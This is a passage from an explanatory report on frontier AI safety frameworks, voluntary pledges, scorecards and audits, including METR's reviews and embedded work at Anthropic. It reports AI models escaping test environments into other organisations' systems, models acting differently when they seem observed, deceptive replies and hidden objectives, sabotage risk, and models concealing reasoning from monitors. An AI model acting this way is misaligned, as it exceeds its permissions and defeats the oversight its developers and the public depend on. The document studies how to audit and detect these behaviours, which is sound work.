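Suppose a model could help someone make a nerve agent. The company first sets a capability threshold, such as "the model gives a chemistry student enough help to succeed", and then tests whether the model has crossed it. Testers often use a version that does not refuse requests and give it extra tools, to find out what the model could do if misused. If the model has crossed the threshold, the framework requires safeguards, perhaps filters on chemistry questions and tighter security around the weights. Someone then decides whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or continue training it. OpenAI applied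 a threshold from its own framework when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability.

Seven outside experts assessed these frameworks for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. Of the nine companies they graded, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published a framework, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not. The experts gave those four some credit for signing safety commitments, though one expert dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

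The experts found weaknesses at nearly every step. Companies rarely set numerical thresholds, so two honest people could disagree about whether the same results showed that a model had crossed one. The most direct test for the nerve agent danger would be a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm. No company had run one on the flagship model the experts considered. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use, so staff had already been exposed to any dangers the tests were meant to find.

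The last step, deciding whether to release a model, may be the weakest. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release that executives wanted. Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment, and xAI's does not specify who decides, which led one expert to call its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Anthropic's framework got the best grade, a B-, partly because the company has a named officer responsible for the policy and provides for outside reviews of its risk reports.

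### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

A company can avoid breaking its safety framework by changing it first. Many changes are sensible, because new risks appear and companies learn more about known ones. Google DeepMind, for example, has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. But a company can also remove a rule just before it becomes inconvenient, and anyone who then checks the company's conduct against the current version will find that it has complied.

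In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a commitment to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new version offers only "consideration" of a pause, and that depends on what competitors are doing.

The case for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little. If Anthropic stopped alone, competitors that may be less careful would still build the dangerous models, and Anthropic would lose its influence over how the industry develops. Anthropic has since endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop together under identical and verifiable conditions. OpenAI takes much the same position, and neither company has agreed to stop first.

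The experts on the index's panel criticized Anthropic's retreat. One wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They also described a "moving goalpost", and the institute recommends that Anthropic restore the old commitment. They object that every company can cite its competitors as a reason to loosen its commitments. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, Google DeepMind has in effect voided its pause commitments, and Meta has weakened its commitments. If each company is strict only when the others are, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

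Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone would do little good, and a company that sincerely believes this should not pretend otherwise. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise, which was valuable because it did not depend on them. Outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic had paused, but it is much harder for them to check whether it has considered pausing or judged a competitor reasonably.

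The episode also shows that a company may lose little by breaking or withdrawing a pledge. The retreat brought bad publicity, including Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but Anthropic still came first in the index, leading in five of its six areas, including safety frameworks. Customers who wanted to switch in protest would have had trouble finding a company with a firmer commitment to pause.

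### The White House Accord of 2026

In August 2026 the US government tried a voluntary framework that the public could not read. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House agreed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes it as a framework for developers of models at least as capable as today's most advanced ones. The government may have had security reasons for keeping the text private, but a secret pledge cannot work through reputation, because outsiders cannot accuse a company of breaking terms they have not seen.

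On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a public pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The executives were Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, xAI's Elon Musk, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments.

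The text takes up only a page, plus another for the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its "four layers of controls and audits":

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risks of cyber, biological and chemical attacks. It also makes sure that the models do not hack into other systems.
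2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The mention of hacking came after Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got out of a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

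The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) reproduces much of the Accord, including a passage saying that it may make sense to turn the measures into law "over time". For now there is no penalty for ignoring them. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

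The outside assessment improves on the 2023 pledges, in which companies promised to let outsiders attack their models but not judge whether the companies' own controls worked. The Accord is also far shorter and clearer about who reports to whom. However, it sets no deadline for the four layers, doesn't define "independent" and doesn't require companies to publish the auditor's findings. Those findings go to the board committee, so a company could comply fully with the Accord without the public learning anything about its models, and the public might not learn of a breach either.

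xAI will be an interesting test. In the Future of Life Institute's July index, an expert had found that the company's framework lacked "any advisory, audit, or oversight body". Musk has therefore promised at least two things, an outside auditor and a board committee, for which the experts had seen no provision at his company. For a company that already had both, signing would require much less.

Rost considers voluntary commitments by frontier developers the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements the paper compares, but includes them because Rost regards them as the mechanism that actually governs the most capable models.

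### What the scorecards can show

The pledges provide for little or no public checking, so most of what outsiders know about compliance comes from scorecards like those of Wang and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute.

For its latest index, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research, news reports and its own survey, which five of the nine companies answered. It arranged the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute then averaged the grades, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0. These are the overall results, with three of the six areas:

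| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
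| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

(The institute also gives OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one place, but a C+ starts at 2.3.)

The order at the top of the institute's ranking is fairly credible. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also took the first three places in the study by Wang and colleagues, who used a different method and older evidence. The scores themselves are much less meaningful, because they depend on how strict the graders are. Meta scored 67% in that study but got a D+ from the institute. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. The institute's experts graded companies against what they thought adequate for the risks, and no company came close to that standard.

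Both scorecards rely mainly on what companies choose to reveal. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing poor safety practices from mere secrecy. It did not grade how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they seldom disclose it. A low grade for Mistral or DeepSeek, neither of which answered the survey, is therefore good evidence that outsiders have little reason to trust the company, but weaker evidence that it is careless.

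The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's own views. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A careful company could reasonably decline to endorse the statement. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

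There is some evidence that scorecards are useful to campaigners. Kogen (cited by Wang and colleagues) interviewed companies and civil society groups about an older index that rates technology companies on users' rights, and found that it had given social movements clear, newsworthy information. It is harder to show that a scorecard changes a company's behaviour. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the latest safety index after publishing a fuller framework, but it would have had to prepare for approaching American and European legal deadlines whatever its grade.

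Scorecards also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's C, for example, rests on evidence from before its unreleased model's intrusion in July 2026.

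## How an audit works and what access it needs

In an audit, an independent party checks a company's claims or conduct against a standard, using information that the public cannot see. Scorecards, by contrast, depend on what companies choose to reveal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how audits of frontier developers could work. It compares them mainly with financial audits, in which auditors read a firm's private accounts and publish an opinion that investors can rely on.

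They concluded that, as of December 2025, audits of this kind did not yet exist for frontier AI. Most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer. They usually tested it once and paid little attention to how the company made its decisions.

### The steps of an audit

An audit of the invented company's claim that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests would begin with a contract that fixes the scope. The contract might cover only the public chatbot, or also the versions that staff use internally. Brundage and colleagues want audits as a whole to cover deliberate misuse, unintended system behavior, theft and tampering, and harms from people's relationship with AI, such as emotional dependence.

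An audit can be almost useless if its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. Auditors should therefore be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

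The auditor also needs a standard that settles, for example, whether half an answer counts as a refusal and how hard the testers may try to trick the model. The standard can come from law, industry practice or the company's own policies. But *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous AI audit. An auditor who relies on the company's policies can find out only whether the company follows them. Whatever the standard is, the auditor should write down the pass mark before testing, so that nobody can change it after seeing the results.

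Next, the company gives the auditor access to the model and to records such as test results, incident reports and meeting notes. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. He is exaggerating, but an engineer can probably tell an auditor quickly which few documents matter.

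Then the auditor tests the model. In the invented case, she writes her own dangerous requests in several languages and tries to get around the model's refusals. She repeats some of the company's tests to see whether it reported the results honestly, and she checks that she is testing the same model the company sells. The company must not see or keep her questions, because it could train the model to pass them. She can plant distinctive text in the questions, which would help her detect later whether the company trained the model on them.

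The model's own behaviour may also make an audit unreliable. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of conversations do not help anyone anticipate new problems. An auditor probably needs both this sampling and a method for anticipating new problems, since each makes up for a weakness in the other.

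The auditor draws a finding from the results, perhaps that the claim holds in English but not in Welsh. The company sees a draft and can correct factual errors or supply evidence she missed, but it cannot negotiate the conclusion. If it refused her access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think she should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

The auditor's report gives the scope of the audit, anything left out and why, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, how confident the auditor is, and what the company should fix. The board and senior executives read the full report, and regulators sometimes do too. The public gets a summary or a redacted version, so the audit's value to outsiders depends heavily on who decides what to withhold.

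Finally, the company fixes the fault and the auditor tests again. Even a good result applies only to the version of the model and the safety settings that were tested. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-changing matters, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor settings that change from day to day. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should invalidate an audit.

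### Auditing a model and auditing a company

An audit of a model establishes how that model behaves. An audit of a company establishes whether the company controls the risks from everything it builds and uses. It is tempting to infer the second from the first, and Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". They describe four ways to make it:

- The auditor examines the best-known product, but the company also has research models, special versions for certain customers, and internal tools with wider permissions.
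- The company relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool after the audit. The model is the same, but the system now behaves differently.
- Each part is safe but the combination is not. A model may refuse a harmful task in one conversation and still help complete it when a larger program splits the task into many steps.
- The company protects its public product well and its weights badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the filters the auditor tested.

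The last of these is a realistic worry, as at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

A company audit therefore also covers computing hardware and governance. Records of how the company used its chips can reveal a training run it did not mention, and interviews can reveal that staff ignore a policy that looks good on paper.

Brundage and colleagues consider the company the most important thing to audit. That seems right for firms with dozens of models in use at once, but a company audit relies more on interviews and judgment, so a second auditor would find it harder to repeat. It also can't replace tests of the models, because a company may have sensible procedures, follow them all and still sell a model that explains how to make a nerve agent.

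### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. A higher level means that the auditor has better grounds for the conclusion, even if the conclusion is that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What it can find | What it can miss |
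|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Glaring faults; obvious gaps between policy and documents | Well-hidden capabilities; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
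| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; surprise inspections; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

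At AAL-1 the auditor relies mostly on what the company tells her. She might report that in three weeks she found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 she relies mainly on evidence she gathered herself, and could confirm that the company followed its own rules before a release. At AAL-3 she could rule out secret training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant to convince someone who assumes the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control and suggest it might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

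They recommend AAL-1 as the current minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, perhaps those whose systems are within three months of the state of the art. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. AAL-4 was not yet feasible, but they thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 with enough investment.

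AAL-1, the recommended minimum, can't detect a company that intends to deceive, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries would not call it an audit at all. The levels are a preliminary sketch based on other industries and the judgment of the 48 authors, not on a count of the faults that auditors find at each level. Several authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits, although such people also know the work best.

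### How many tests are enough

An auditor who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs can still learn a lot if she sends enough of them. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans, and she wants to measure the gap between two groups' approval rates. She sends the model *n* applications from each group.

If the true approval rate in a group is *p*, the rate she observes has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. This is largest when *p* is one half, where it comes to 1/(4*n*). To get the variance of the gap she adds the variances for the two groups, which gives 1/(2*n*). Her estimate will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap about 95% of the time, so her margin of error is

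1.96 × √(1/(2*n*))

To get the margin down to 0.02, or two percentage points, she needs

*n* = 1.96² / (2 × 0.02²) = 4,802

That is 4,802 applications per group, or 9,604 in all. Halving the margin would take four times as many. With only 100 per group, the margin is about 0.14, so she could easily miss serious discrimination. If approval is rare, with both rates near 10%, about 1,730 applications per group are enough for the original margin.

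A program can easily send a model nearly 10,000 loan applications, which would be a great burden for a human loan officer to review. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that AI systems suit this sort of audit because they are easy to query repeatedly.

For rare failures the arithmetic is less encouraging. Suppose the auditor sends the invented company's model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. The failure rate might still not be zero. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of such requests, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row is

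(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

When *p* is 0.1%, this chance is about 5%, and it is smaller for any higher failure rate. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of tests. But if people send the model a million dangerous requests, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 dangerous answers. To lower the limit to one in a million, she would need about three million tests without a failure.

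The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If she took 30 requests and reworded each of them 100 times, and the model treated all the versions of a request alike, she would in effect have run 30 tests. The limit would then be about 10%.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to the kind of request she tested. If the system refused three thousand requests in English, she would not learn from this that it answers one in five when they are translated. People with bad intentions will look for such gaps. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue more generally in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions.

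### Black-box and white-box access

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to different words. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while it handles an input. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the company made and tested the model.

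White-box access makes it easier to find inputs that cause failures. The auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the model and work towards a failure step by step, whereas with black-box access she has to guess or search. Some of the inputs that researchers have found with white-box access look like gibberish, and a human tester would be very unlikely to try them. Researchers have also developed such attacks on open models and then used them successfully on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose internals they could not see. An auditor with only black-box access can therefore sometimes reuse attacks that were developed with white-box access to other models.

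Fine-tuning can reveal dangerous abilities that a model does not normally show. Several studies have found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a model's training to refuse. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can find out what someone who stole its weights could make it do.

Internal access might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues describe a model that may tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor can look for suspicious examples in the outputs, but with access to the activations she can also check whether the model internally distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If she found no trace of that distinction, she would have better evidence than the outputs alone could give that the model treats both groups alike.

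Cen and Alur argue for black-box access because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system, works regardless of what is inside it, and carries less risk than deeper access. Their argument conflicts with that of Casper and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest, since Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leave open when an auditor needs more. But they also say that black-box results are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice, which is harder to accept now that Transluce has found models adapting to whoever seems to be asking.

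Companies resist deeper access mainly because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't have to take the weights away. They could send their tests to run on the company's servers, or work on its premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's 300 or so inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts could penalize leaks. Casper and colleagues also suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies keep hiring them. This is a good point about know-how, but each auditor still adds another person who could leak something. The technical protections are also immature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system that protects both sides' secrets, but as of January 2026 only on small models that were not in commercial use.

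### Measuring what access adds

Casper and colleagues built their case mostly from other people's research and did not measure how much an audit improves with each extra degree of access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to do so. (Cen also co-wrote the 2024 defence of black-box access.)

The study simulated an auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. It varied the probe's access to the audited model, the amount of data the probe had, and the probe's size, which represented the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's raw score or word probabilities, then its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with those nearest the output. The study ran every combination of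 access, data and size 64 times.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The test used 1,650 small trained classifiers with gaps of different sizes. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

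The probes used 100 queries or fewer, far below the 9,604 in the loan example. But they were trained on more than a thousand similar classifiers whose gaps Goyal and colleagues already knew. A real auditor has no such collection, so she should plan on 9,604 queries.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. That input was as similar as possible to the real one, and the model was about equally confident about both, but it made the opposite decision. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random substituted answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

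Probes that saw only the model's decisions scored about 0.50, however much data or computing power they had, because a bare "yes" doesn't show which input produced it. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Even with full access, the average probe scored only roughly 0.7, so it still missed a lot. A real auditor would have other ways to catch the developer, such as comparing the answers she gets with those ordinary customers get.

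The third task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had judged simple statements, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city, after being told to either answer truthfully or deceive. The probe had to identify which replies were lies without access to the instructions.

The probes scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, they scored 0.98, and further layers added almost nothing. Probes that could read only the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so a rule about access that suits one model may not suit another.

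Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on new kinds of lie. The model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions, deliberately picked the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, or misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most data, the probes had averaged 0.99 on the lies they trained on, but only 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice lies they were close to guessing, at 0.49 for one model and 0.47 for another. Extra data often made the probes slightly worse.

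They may have learned to recognise when a model is following an instruction to deceive, rather than to recognise lying in general. Consistent with this, on the one model with data for all the new kinds of lie, the scores fell least for lies about character, where the model had sometimes also been told to lie.

These results partly support Casper and colleagues. Outputs alone were useless for spotting single substituted answers and clearly second best for detecting familiar lies. However, most of the benefit in lie detection came from access to a single hidden layer, which a company could share without handing over its weights. For the fairness gap, an auditor would gain more from extra queries than from more access.

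Goyal and colleagues did not test several of the methods that Casper and colleagues value most, including fine-tuning and the study of training data. They cite an experiment by Marks and others in which one team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. This is better evidence for deep access than any of the three tasks provides, though it is only one experiment.

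The fairness and substitution results come from tiny classifiers with five inputs and 865 parameters each, but some of the points they illustrate apply to models of any size. A gap in approval rates is always a property of the model's outputs, and a bare "yes" doesn't show which input produced it. The exact gains from each layer may not carry over, so regulators should not write them into rules for a model billions of times larger.

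The lie detection results are closer to the real problem, but they come from one set of test data, and the probes were trained on lies that the models were instructed to tell. An auditor of a frontier model would worry most about lies the model tells without being instructed to, and would have few labelled examples of those to train a probe on.

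## Who controls the audit: evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders learn little from an audit if the company picks the auditors, decides what they see and edits what they publish. Frontier developers have faced this problem since late 2025, when METR began reviewing Anthropic's written arguments about the risks from its models. A year later, METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices. They now see far more than before, but the public has not always learned more as a result.

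### METR's reviews of the risk reports

In a risk report, a company states how large it thinks the risks from its models are and gives its evidence. Anthropic wrote its first in the summer of 2025, about the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would sabotage the work of the people relying on it. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low.

METR published a review of the report that October. It had read the report with and without Anthropic's redactions, and found the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic also gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about its monitoring. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that reasoning about a bad goal might be simple, or even "instinctual", in which case the tests in the report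 could miss it.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy, which included five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version. METR also had a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The May 2026 review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". It had considered only full automation, although a model could greatly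 speed up dangerous research while people still did some of the work.

METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields and nobody had publicly reported that it had. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. The main finding was that Anthropic had reached a plausible answer by a poor argument, and a reader who looked only for METR's verdict would have missed it. Anthropic might have been reassured by the same argument about a more dangerous model.

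METR published two versions of this review. The first assessed the report as METR originally received it, and the second took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. METR told readers to rely on the first, which was sensible because otherwise a company could correct its mistakes after the review and appear never to have made them.

These reviews, which Brundage and colleagues put at the lowest of their four assurance levels, relied mostly on evidence that Anthropic had chosen and supplied. Anthropic also controlled publication in at least some cases. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and some methods after its comments. But readers see only the reviews a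 company did not veto, so published reviews are weaker evidence of openness than they appear.

The terms of a pilot that METR ran with four companies in early 2026 raised a similar difficulty. A company could withdraw without METR announcing it, which probably made it easier to persuade companies to join. But if the company with the worst results withdrew, the public would read only about the other three and conclude that the industry was in better shape than it was. Publishing the list of participants before the work starts would solve this, though some companies might then refuse to take part.

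### The September pledges

By autumn 2026, several evaluators were arguing that they needed to work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses OpenAI's July intrusion into Hugging Face as its example, because no test of a finished model could have caught it. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, also wants evaluators to examine the procedures around a model, including whether the company's monitors cover every internal use and what staff do when an alarm goes off.

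In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Embedded evaluators work inside the company and have access to its internal systems and staff. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September.

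Both companies also promised evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said the companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

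The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. According to one of Reuters' sources, the companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Employees might well speak less frankly to evaluators while a colleague was watching. The ban would do less harm, but it would further reduce the small pool of available experts. METR has since agreed to assess both companies, so any such ban can apply only to individuals, not whole organisations.

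Their fear had some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive. A team with access to a frontier developer's internal data would be a much more attractive target.

Better security can prevent theft, but it can't settle what an evaluator should publish, because the same fact is often both a trade secret and evidence of risk. If a company found a way to train models much faster, its competitors would want to know the method, and the public would have good reason to know that training had sped up.

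### Working at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and office space. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says the company was in early talks with Hugging Face.

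*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), describes the new terms, which gave METR more freedom than Jurkovic and colleagues had. Anthropic gave up its veto but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

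METR's first major publication from inside Anthropic, released on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors may develop new models faster than people can check them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the investigation for eleven weeks. They held around fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

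Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported the figure the same day. But METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. At 1.3 times the earlier pace, a year of work yields as much progress as about 16 months did before, and at 3 times it yields as much as three years did.

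Readers could inspect some of the evidence. METR calculated that scores on Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks, were growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

METR found other evidence more persuasive than these benchmark results, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, far more than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks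 earlier. This was the first big test of embedded evaluation, and METR may have been working under older terms because it had started in August, before the announcement.

Anthropic also controlled the review in other ways. It could decline individual requests for information, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, although METR got more access than it had expected. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so there is no evidence that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But the public would still want to know how the computing power was divided, and a financial auditor would be alarmed if a client withdrew part of its accounts midway through an audit.

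### Were the redactions justified?

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The argument about speed has some force, because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would increase the danger METR was there to measure.

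The competitive argument for redaction is stronger for methods than for results. A competitor could use a description of a new training technique. A single number for how much the technique had helped would probably be less useful, though a competitor might still use it to decide which ideas to pursue. Outsiders can't judge how much of the redacted material described methods and how much reported results.

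*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a trusted evaluator cannot simply read the evidence on everyone's behalf, because the science of how AI systems might escape human control is very young. The field has no settled methods of measurement, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Talk of "auditing" is therefore premature until experts have seen the evidence and argued about how to interpret it.

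The November assessment supports her. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. One honest reader could have passed on what clear evidence meant, but because this evidence was ambiguous, it would have been useful for others to see it. Anthropic could have allowed this without publishing anything, for instance by showing the redacted passages to a second evaluator.

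The right to disclose redactions was still valuable. Without it, readers would have assumed that the published evidence was complete and would not have known that they were mostly relying on METR's judgment.

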